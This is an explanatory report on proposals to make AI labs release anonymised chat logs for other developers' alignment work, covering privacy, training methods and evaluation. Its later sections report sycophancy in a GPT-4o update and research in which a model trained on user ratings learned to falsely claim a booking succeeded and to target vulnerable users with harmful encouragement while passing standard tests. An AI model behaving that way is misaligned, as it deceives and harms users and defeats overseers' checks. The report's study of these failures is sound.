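# Requiring AI labs to release anonymised user conversations to help align other developers' models

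## What would be released, and who has proposed it

Companies that run AI chatbots record what people type and what the model answers. The largest of these records belong to a few frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Together they hold billions of conversations, and other developers see almost none of them. The conversations show where models mislead people, give bad advice or help with things they should refuse, and developers who can't see these failures have a harder time fixing them.

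One possible remedy is a law requiring a leading lab to publish its users' conversations, with identities removed, so that other developers could use them for alignment. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, without deceiving or harming people. Whether such a law is a good idea depends heavily on details this summary leaves open, starting with what counts as a conversation.

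### What a conversation log contains

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's messages and the model's replies, in order, with any files, images or voice recordings the user supplied and any calls the model made to tools such as web search. It also includes any metadata the company saves. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, divides this metadata into two kinds. Metadata about the conversation includes timestamps, a session number, the version of the model, errors, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and whether the user flagged a reply or asked for a new one. Metadata about the user includes their account identifier, device and location.

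A published record would probably contain less detail. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) merged existing public chat datasets into one format with eight fields: a conversation ID, the text, the model's name, a random number standing in for the user, the time, the source dataset, details about the user such as location, and details about the conversation such as language and ratings.

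The user number is probably the most consequential of the eight, though it looks harmless because it contains no facts about anyone. It lets a reader link everything one person asked over months, which is valuable to researchers but also makes re-identification (working out whom a supposedly anonymous record is about) much easier.

Even a complete log leaves out the user's purpose. Nicholas gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for an email chasing an overdue payment. The text would be the same whether the email was a phishing scam or an awkward note to an associate. Developers will therefore often be unable to learn from logs when a model should refuse.

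### How labs use logs

Production data means logs from a model's real use, as opposed to tests or paid data collection. Labs use it mainly in post-training, the stage that comes after a model has learned from general text and that shapes how it answers and what it refuses.

OpenAI's alignment blog describes how developers sample real chats to check whether the model behaved as it should and how common each kind of failure is. When a lab finds a failure, it can write better replies and train the model to imitate them. It can also collect preference data, which records which of two or more replies a person judged better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes each data point as a dialogue that ends on the human's turn, together with two candidate replies. The lab trains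 a reward model on many such pairs to score replies. Under the usual formula, the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The lab then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well.

An ordinary log has the dialogue and one reply, which is only part of what this needs. A second reply exists only if the user asked for another, and even then the log may not show which one the user preferred. Bai and colleagues got their comparisons from crowdworkers. Companies do ask users for a thumbs up or down, but according to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a lack of standards and guidance limits how far they use that feedback to fine-tune models. A duty to release only the raw text would therefore leave the lab with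 most of the judgements of how good the replies were.

### What labs already do with chats

AI companies already train their own models on users' conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. It concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies do not mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface.

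Companies tend to exclude business customers' data from training, so a release would draw mostly on the chats of ordinary consumers. Four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. How far back a release could reach would vary by lab. Google keeps chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers have read them. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. The study lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely.

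Only Microsoft described removing specific personal details, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from chats before training. Data without these direct identifiers is called de-identified, though a person may still be traceable from it. Anonymised data meets a stricter standard, under which nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. King and colleagues doubt that removing identifiers resolves the privacy problem, because people also reveal who they are through context. They cite reporters who identified at least one person after seeing chats that contract workers had reviewed for Meta.

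Privacy policies are weak evidence of what companies do. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found signs that xAI and Alibaba may have borrowed Anthropic's wording on user feedback, which is a reason not to rely on any single clause. Conversations also reach third parties in ways few users would expect. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited 42 chat platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine leaked users' exact prompts.

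Users who left a default setting alone have let one company train on their chats, but they have not agreed to let strangers download them. Still, a lab that trains on these conversations will find it harder to argue that they are too private for any use beyond answering the user.

### The proposal as five choices

What a rule on sharing user conversations would require of labs depends on five choices. In the strongest version of the proposal, these would be as follows.

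1. **Which lab must release.** Any frontier lab with a very large user base, since its logs cover the widest range of real behaviour.
2. **Which fields.** Messages, replies, model version, ratings, refusals and the lab's own labels of harmful use, but no account, device or location data.
3. **After what treatment.** The lab must anonymise the data. De-identifying it would not be enough.
4. **To whom.** Every other developer, through open release, which means publishing the data so that anyone can download and keep it. The alternative is controlled access, where approved recipients use the data under contract, audit or technical limits.
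5. **For what use.** Training and testing other models so that they behave better.

These answers conflict with each other. Open release is permanent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tell their contributors that they can ask to have old chats removed from the collection, but that someone has very likely saved an earlier copy. The anonymisation therefore has to withstand any re-identification methods people invent later. Open release also makes the fifth choice nearly impossible to enforce, because a lab cannot monitor what an unknown downloader does with a file.

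### Who has proposed what

Several groups want more people to have access to chatbot conversations, though seldom to help align other developers' models. Nicholas wants companies to pilot access for researchers. In late 2023, the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics' *Beyond Red Teaming* urged companies to let users donate their own chats to research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a 2024 memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre for the Federation of American Scientists, called on Congress to require data sharing. In 2026, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, outlined a possible research system for chat transcripts. The ShareLM browser plugin lets people publish their own chats.

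| Proposal | Who releases | Fields | Treatment | Recipients | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas | Chatbot companies, voluntarily | Chats and conversation metadata | Secure analysis rooms, statistical noise, or queries run by the company | Researchers who apply | Evidence for policy |
| NYU Center for Social Media & Politics | Users, through tools companies choose to build | Whatever the user donates | User consent | Researchers | Studying how people use AI |
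| Klyman and colleagues | Large AI platforms, by law | "Basic information" about the platform | Unspecified | Researchers | Outside oversight |
| Center for Humane Technology | Companies and users, voluntarily | Transcripts linked across sessions | Removal of identifying details | Researchers | Studying psychological and social harm |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Users, voluntarily | Chats, ratings, optional demographics | Automatic removal of names, addresses and phone numbers | Anyone | Training, alignment and research |

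Klyman and colleagues' proposal is the only one in the table that would compel companies to share data, and it would require the least, only "basic information". The draft legislation in their memo covers bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) but not the data-sharing duty. The NYU researchers support mandates in principle, but they proposed voluntary donation because Congress had made little progress on a bill to open up social media data and they wanted something sooner.

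Nicholas is wary of the version that would release the most data. In 2024 it was unclear whether any existing technique could protect chats well enough for companies to share them with researchers. No major AI company was known to have tried, though Anthropic has since run a pilot with outside researchers. Nicholas also considers disclosure to competitors a risk to guard against, whereas it would be the purpose of the duty.

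The Center for Humane Technology wants richer records than anyone else because of the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. Parts of the conversations became public only through his family's lawsuit, and the filings describe a relationship that began with homework and changed over many sessions. A researcher who saw only isolated chats could miss that kind of change. One of the center's models for access is Sentinel, the US drug regulator's system, in which researchers send questions to the hospitals and insurers that hold health records and get back only the answers. A rival developer could use such a system to learn how often a failure happens, but would get no conversations to train on.

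ShareLM, a plugin that lets volunteers contribute their chats, has the purpose closest to that of the proposed requirement. It aims to help open developers catch up with companies that use chats to improve their own models. Contributors have 24 hours to delete a chat before it leaves their computer. In 2024 the collection held more than 2.3 million conversations, but the plugin had few users, and much of the collection came from earlier datasets such as WildChat. WildChat contains about one million chats from people who agreed to their release in return for free access to OpenAI models, and evaluators now also use it to test other models. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) warns that self-selected chats may not represent typical use. Its remedy is again privacy-preserving access for researchers.

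The closest proposal to a compulsory release for other developers is a short passage in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023). Huang and Siddarth suggest that companies create high-quality datasets for others to use, "as a norm or a rule", and that these might include data on how people use a deployed model. A body like NIST, the US standards agency, could run a repository for the datasets. One example they give is a well-labelled dataset of harmful uses, which would help other companies meet standards for safe deployment. They also expect the policy to reduce incumbents' advantages, which they see as a benefit. But their more detailed description says that companies "could be encouraged" to contribute, and they do not say whether the repository would hold actual conversations.

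Before ChatGPT existed, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued that labs should openly share the datasets they develop for alignment, and they planned to release their own preference data. They wanted alignment data kept separate from commercial data from the start, because a lab that builds its alignment data from users' chats can cite those users' privacy as a reason to share nothing. Sharing data kept separate in this way would serve much of the requirement's purpose without publishing any customer's conversation.

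Other proposals overlap with part of this idea. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would control commercial developers' access to training data, including feedback from paid annotators. *Position: LLM alignment data should be regulated as mass media* (2026) would regulate alignment datasets like newspapers and television advertising, because they influence every conversation a model has. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, would require each lab to give researchers at rival labs access to the models it uses internally, but not to users' chats. Nobody appears to have made a full case for requiring labs to release user conversations to other developers for alignment. Most proposals are voluntary or are meant to support research rather than rivals' training.

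### The case for a duty

The basic argument is that a badly aligned chatbot can harm people who never chose to use it, such as a pensioner who receives a scam email it wrote or a patient whose clinic relies on its advice. Developers do not bear most of this harm, so they have too little reason to prevent it. A few firms also hold the data that could help. King and colleagues cite an estimate that the six companies they studied have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market, with ChatGPT alone accounting for more than half. None of these companies gains commercially by making a competitor's model safer. Bai and colleagues worried that if alignment becomes part of a company's commercial moat, AI as a whole could end up less safe.

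There is some precedent for overriding commercial secrecy when safety is at stake. Nicholas points out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug and device makers to share clinical trial data with researchers, without major privacy risks to patients. But the recipients there are researchers, and people who enter a trial know they are taking part in a study.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that harm to bystanders does not establish. The first is that other developers' models misbehave because they lack data, rather than because their makers put little effort into safety. A careless developer could download the conversations and use them only to make its product more popular. The second is that the missing data is users' conversations, when a set of labelled failures might work as well. The people who wrote the conversations did not choose this arrangement either,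 so the requirement would protect some bystanders partly by burdening others.

Three objections recur in the rest of the debate. People tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and removing their names may not stop a stranger from identifying them. The published conversations would include prompts that got a model to misbehave, which people with bad intentions could copy. Rivals could also use the replies for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it copies the other's abilities or style. The first lab would then be paying to improve its competitors' products.

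## How conversations could train another developer's model, and when they make it worse

Developers who downloaded a frontier lab's conversations could train on them in four main ways. They could teach a model to imitate the replies, or keep the users' prompts and generate new replies to train on. They could turn users' ratings, corrections and rephrasings into preference data. Or they could use the prompts as tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

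Each use needs different parts of the log.

| Use | Fields it needs | Fields that help | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating replies | Users' messages, the model's replies | Ratings, model version | A way to pick out the good replies |
| Generating new replies | Users' messages | Original replies, as context in long chats | A model that writes good replies |
| Making preference data | Messages, replies, and the user's rating or next message | A number linking one person's chats | A filter for bad or purely personal feedback |
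| Reinforcement learning | Users' messages | Original replies, as context | A reward model or another way to score replies |

None of these requires account, device or location data, but they do require users' own words, which are probably the hardest part of a log to anonymise.

Small developers have trained models on chatbot conversations since 2023. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, came from fine-tuning (further training) one of Meta's Llama models on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser plugin called ShareGPT. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, ShareGPT collected more than 400,000 conversations, and about 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the plugin's data interface shut down. The OpenAssistant project didn't use ChatGPT; volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) counts about 46,000 of these conversations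 from 13,500 people. Both projects have ended, and more recent experiments give a better idea of what a release would be worth.

### Imitating the replies

A developer can train a model to imitate logged conversations by showing it each conversation up to the assistant's turn and adjusting it so that the logged reply becomes more likely. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model, using raw conversations from their own dataset, WildChat, gathered up to July 2023. They called the result WildLlama.

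A team at Cornell and the Allen Institute for AI post-trained WildLlama on nothing but raw WildChat logs and roughly matched Meta's own chat version of Llama-2. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten. WildLlama averaged 6.35, against 6.26 for Meta's version and 6.13 for Vicuna, though it did slightly worse than Meta's version on the second part of the questions. GPT-3.5, which took part in about three-quarters of WildChat's conversations, scored 7.94.

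The same method made a newer model worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on replies from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for user feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares its answers with a reference model's, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 81.9% to 73.2%, and it also got worse at knowledge questions and at hard maths and coding prompts, improving only at creative writing. The researchers point out that some of the replies came from GPT-3.5, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests. Users had also expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the WildFeedback conversations, though the way the subset was selected means this figure overstates the problem in ordinary logs.

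Imitation therefore helps only when the logged reply is better than what the recipient's model would have written. Most developers' models are weaker than a frontier lab's current one, so they would benefit from that lab's fresh logs, but perhaps not from logs held back for a year or two of privacy checks. Imitation is also a form of distillation, so this use of the logs could do the most commercial harm to the lab that releases them.

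### Keeping the prompts and generating new replies

A developer can avoid stale replies by keeping only the users' prompts and generating new replies. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 openly available models answer WildChat's prompts. They then built a training mix called Re-Wild. About two-thirds of it was WildChat prompts with replies from Qwen2.5-72B, a large Alibaba model, and the rest was knowledge questions and algebra. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on average across nine benchmarks when trained on Re-Wild than when trained on Tulu 3, a strong public mix from the Allen Institute for AI, even though Re-Wild had only 40% as many examples.

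This does not show that the real prompts caused the gain, because Re-Wild and Tulu 3 also differ in their replies and other ingredients. The replies matter a great deal. Training on 250,000 conversations with replies from Qwen2.5-72B gave a score of 41.0 on AlpacaEval, while the same number with replies from Cohere's larger Command R+ gave 13.4. Larger models did not always provide better replies, and on three of the nine benchmarks the best ones came from a model with fewer than ten billion parameters. More conversations usually helped, but with the original GPT replies the benefit tapered off fairly quickly.

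Generating replies also takes little computing. The whole collection took about 10,000 hours on high-end chips, or roughly 200 hours for each model's answers to a million conversations. Feuer and Hegde were surprised to find that different models' replies were unusually similar. If a rule released only users' messages, recipients would therefore lose less than it might seem, at least for this purpose.

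Long conversations are harder to reuse, though, because if a developer replaces the first reply, the user's next message responds to an answer that no longer exists. For example, "No, the other one" makes no sense after a reply that offered one option. Developers can train on opening messages alone, but they would then lose the later turns, where most corrections appear.

### Turning reactions into preference data

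Preference training compares two replies to the same prompt. If a log contains only one, the user's reaction can help a developer produce the second. For example, if a user complains that an answer was too vague, the developer can have a model rewrite it to address the complaint, then record the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected.

Users often complain about the model's responses. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% were retries with some feedback on what was wrong, and another 5% repeated the request without feedback. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

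Random labelling errors make a reward model underestimate how much people prefer one reply to another. The usual formula is often written P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores. Suppose an accurate reply deserves a score 0.8 higher than a flattering one. People should prefer it sigmoid(0.8) = 69% of the time. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, perhaps because users click the wrong button or software misreads a complaint, the accurate reply wins only 80% × 69% + 20% × 31%, or about 61%, of the recorded comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels would estimate a gap of ln(0.614/0.386), or about 0.46, instead of 0.8.

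Random errors on this scale are a minor problem. The accurate reply still wins most comparisons, and about three times as many comparisons would restore the developer's confidence in the ranking. A frontier lab's logs could easily supply them. Errors that consistently favour one kind of reply do more damage. If 30% of users always choose the flattering reply and the rest judge as before, the accurate reply wins only 0.7 × 69%, or about 48%, of comparisons. The reward model then scores the flattering reply higher, and more data from the same users doesn't help.

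Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on replies rewritten to address users' complaints. An AI judge, trying to judge as each user would, compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to WildChat users. Training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. A control model, trained on replies generated from scratch without the complaints, reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on the feedback. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the complaints made almost no difference. The model trained with them scored 35.2%, and the control scored 34.7%.

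In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got results that are harder to interpret. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 conversations at a time and fine-tuned two older 7B models on those replies. They tested the models on MT-Bench and on WildBench, a harder set of longer requests from real users. With prompts from WildChat, Vicuna 7B scored as follows:

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
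|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to prompts that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New replies that took the complaints into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints produced the best score on short questions and the worst on the hard ones in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench already spell out what they want, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may stray from its instructions. They also tried training models to favour replies that drew praise and avoid replies that drew complaints, which made Vicuna slightly worse on WildBench.

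Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), who created ShareLM, dispute the idea that feedback is too noisy to use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they had models revise flawed replies with and without the user's feedback. In 1,000 real cases, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. A small model managed 53% and 26%. They then asked a strong AI judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. For the large model's revisions, the judge chose the corrected reply only 34% of the time.

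If they are right, benchmarks that rely on AI judges, including those used by Liu and colleagues, understate the value of feedback. But part of their result is almost true by construction, because a model that sees the complaint while revising is more likely to address it. On real data, their automatic check of whether a reply fixed the problem also agreed poorly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The evidence is stronger from their artificial cases, where they planted known errors in good answers and agreement was 0.81. In these cases, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 43% to 78%. These experiments measure how well models revise individual replies, and a model trained on the revisions might improve by less.

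Another method skips the rewriting. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare how likely a model is to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) of a reply before and after it sees the user's next message. The training signal for a token is

log [P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(token, given the conversation alone)].

If the user's reaction cuts a token's probability from 40% to 10%, the signal is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects, and the method penalises the extra words. An unrelated follow-up produces a signal close to zero, so the developer doesn't need to label which messages contain feedback.

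Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. They report that Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and improved by a point or two on most other tests. Qwen3-4B gained about eight points on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard maths and coding prompts. Training on a random sample of WildChat conversations gave smaller gains and a slight loss on those hard prompts. These results are the best evidence so far that raw logs can improve another developer's model without ratings, but the gains are mostly modest.

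### Using prompts as tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs the least information from the logged conversations. Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 replies to each prompt in a selected set from WildChat, scored the replies with a publicly available reward model, and trained the model to favour its best reply over its worst. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 20.9% to 77.0%, by far the largest gain in any of these experiments.

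They also tried a version in which the reward model was given a summary of each user's past conversations. This raised the AlpacaEval figure only to 77.9% and made no real difference on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. It did help with personalisation, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%. A release intended for alignment could therefore probably leave out the number that links one person's chats without harming training much, though researchers who study cases like Adam Raine's would still want it.

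It is unclear how much of the gain came from using real people's prompts, because there was no comparison with prompts made up by paid writers or a model. Jin and colleagues did measure how varied the prompts were, using software to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and then averaging the distances between prompts. WildChat scored 0.865, only slightly higher than HelpSteer2 at 0.848, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF scored 0.751. The latter two are public sets of preference data.

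Having many different users seems to matter more. In experiments with rewritten replies, training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten people. This favours a release from a lab with a very large user base, but it doesn't show how many users are enough, and a few thousand volunteers might provide much of the same benefit.

Simulated users can also fill some gaps in conversation data. Jin and colleagues found no open dataset of real users working through hard reasoning problems, so they used software to simulate a user pointing out which step of a maths solution looked wrong. Training on these exchanges raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. A compulsory release might supply real exchanges of this kind, but this result suggests developers can get something similar without one.

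### Helpfulness, safety and honesty

Nearly all of these gains are in helpfulness. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model answers well, follows instructions or knows facts. A model could do well on all of them and still help a stalker find someone's address. The proposed requirement is meant to reduce failures like that, so the experiments support it only indirectly.

Training on raw logs may even make a model refuse too rarely. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 6.6% of the model's replies in WildChat as toxic, mostly because of sexual content in the conversations. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1% of replies in their WildChat samples. A developer who imitated the whole log would therefore train on at least six flagged replies for every refusal. Not every flagged reply is dangerous, and a frontier lab's current models probably produce fewer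 of them, but the imbalance still makes it unwise to imitate replies without filtering them.

Praise from users is an especially poor sign that a reply was good. Liu and colleagues compared the toxicity of three groups of user messages from each of two chat datasets: 1,000 whose replies drew praise, 1,000 whose replies drew complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

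Conversations are a little more promising for training honesty, at least where honesty means getting facts right. Several of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted were factual, such as a swapped name or a reversed cause and effect, and feedback helped models fix them. But users can correct only the errors they notice. Someone who believes a comforting falsehood has no reason to complain about it, and may well give the response a thumbs up.

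Logs could in principle improve safety more directly. A developer could take prompts the releasing lab had labelled as harmful, write suitable refusals and train on those, or use the prompts in reinforcement learning with a scorer that penalises compliance. This seems to be the most promising use for the proposal's purpose. It needs the harmful prompts and their labels, which are a tiny part of the log, but not millions of ordinary conversations.

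### When users reward the wrong behaviour

The best-known warning about user ratings is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company thought the signal was often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company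 said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode doesn't prove that ratings alone cause sycophancy. It does show that sycophancy is hard to catch. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and released the update anyway. A smaller developer training on OpenAI's ratings might have neither expert testers nor the stronger reward signal to balance the ratings.

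Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme version of the problem. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. In one setting, when a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because admitting the error drew bad ratings. In another, where it acted as a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage the harmful urges of users who would reward it for doing so.

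In the most worrying result, only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement, but the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Its average scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Mixing in existing safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on those tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking instead.

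These users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings to bring out such behaviour. A one-off release of logs would also be safer in one respect, because a model trained on another company's old logs can't experiment on the people in them, whereas Williams and colleagues' model kept trying new tactics and learning which ones earned good ratings. The risk returns if the developer uses the published ratings to build a reward model for reinforcement learning. Any bias in the ratings carries over to the reward model's scores, and the new model can learn to exploit it.

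Text corrections are safer than ratings in this respect, since a developer can read a complaint and judge whether it is reasonable. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' follow-up messages may reward evasive or rule-breaking replies, and that their method alone cannot distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model.

### Traits that pass through replies

Replies might also carry traits that no reader can see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A second model trained on the remaining lists became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. If chat logs worked in the same way, a developer could check every sentence and still train a hidden flaw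 from the lab's model into its own.

This is unlikely for most recipients, because Cloud and colleagues found that the two models had to share a base model (the network before post-training). A company that trains its own base model doesn't meet that condition. A developer that builds on an open model from the releasing lab might, if that model has the same base as the model that wrote the logged replies.

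In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile even between matching models. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original network fixed and trains a small addition to it, but disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. They couldn't investigate the original results with OpenAI's models as closely, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, hidden traits look like a minor reason to oppose releasing conversations.

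A more ordinary problem is that a model trained to imitate replies can pick up their visible habits, including their tone, evasions and errors, whatever its base model. Strengths transfer less reliably. Feuer and Hegde compared two source models on six benchmarks, then compared the models trained on their replies. The model trained on the better source's replies scored higher only half the time, no more often than chance. Developers therefore can't assume that training on a well-behaved model's replies will make their own model well behaved.

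### Whether one lab's users and rules suit another model

The people in a log may not want the same things as the recipient's users. Most of the WildChat users whose preferences Jin and colleagues could identify wanted expert, detailed and formal answers. 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow, and 5% liked a casual tone. A children's tutor trained on these conversations would learn the wrong style from the majority.

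The best evidence on this question comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the site's data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. To measure the data's effect, the researchers trained three versions of a 7B Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested each version against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the mix, and 49.9% when it made up 70%.

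On MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the site, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data made the model better at answering Arena questions, but the tests showed little other improvement. Some of the advantage may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the test used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that a developer would gain as much in live voting by people. The criticism is fair, because results on these prompts normally track the live rankings closely but may not for a model trained on data from the same source. Even so, conversations help most with users like the ones who wrote them. A general chatbot company would benefit a good deal from ChatGPT's logs, but a company that sells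 software to hospitals would probably benefit much less.

The mix of users also changes. English prompts fell from over 80% of Chatbot Arena's traffic in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A single release would therefore slowly become less useful, but if labs released conversations regularly, each new release would add to the privacy risk.

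The replies also reflect the releasing lab's rules on medical advice, sexual content, politics and other topics, which may not suit another developer. For example, a service for people with drug addictions may need to answer questions about doses that a general chatbot would refuse. Developers can fix this fairly easily by writing new replies under their own rules, or by having their own staff or models re-rate the old ones.

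Filtering can also remove much of the noise in feedback. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training on rewrites raised the score on their test of real users' requests by 23.4 points with a quality filter and 2.5 points without one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to discard feedback that reflected personal taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

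These repairs have limits. A filter that relies on an AI judge may discard corrections the judge fails to recognise, which is where feedback adds the most. A filter also can't add people who are missing from the log or reveal why someone asked a question. If most users prefer flattery, removing random errors leaves that preference in the data, and the developer has to overrule the ratings with some other standard of a good answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered feedback by asking whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Safety needs a stricter standard, because an answer can please everyone who asks for it and still harm somebody else.

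## How real conversations can test another developer's model

Developers can also use real conversations to test a model without training it on them. Users' ratings matter much less here, because the tester decides what counts as a bad reply. For example, a conversation with someone who enjoys flattery is still a good test of whether a model flatters people.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how a new model will behave once people start using it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's five steps.

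1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. If 20 of 100,000 replies lie about using a tool, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
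5. After release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

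For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They did come closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

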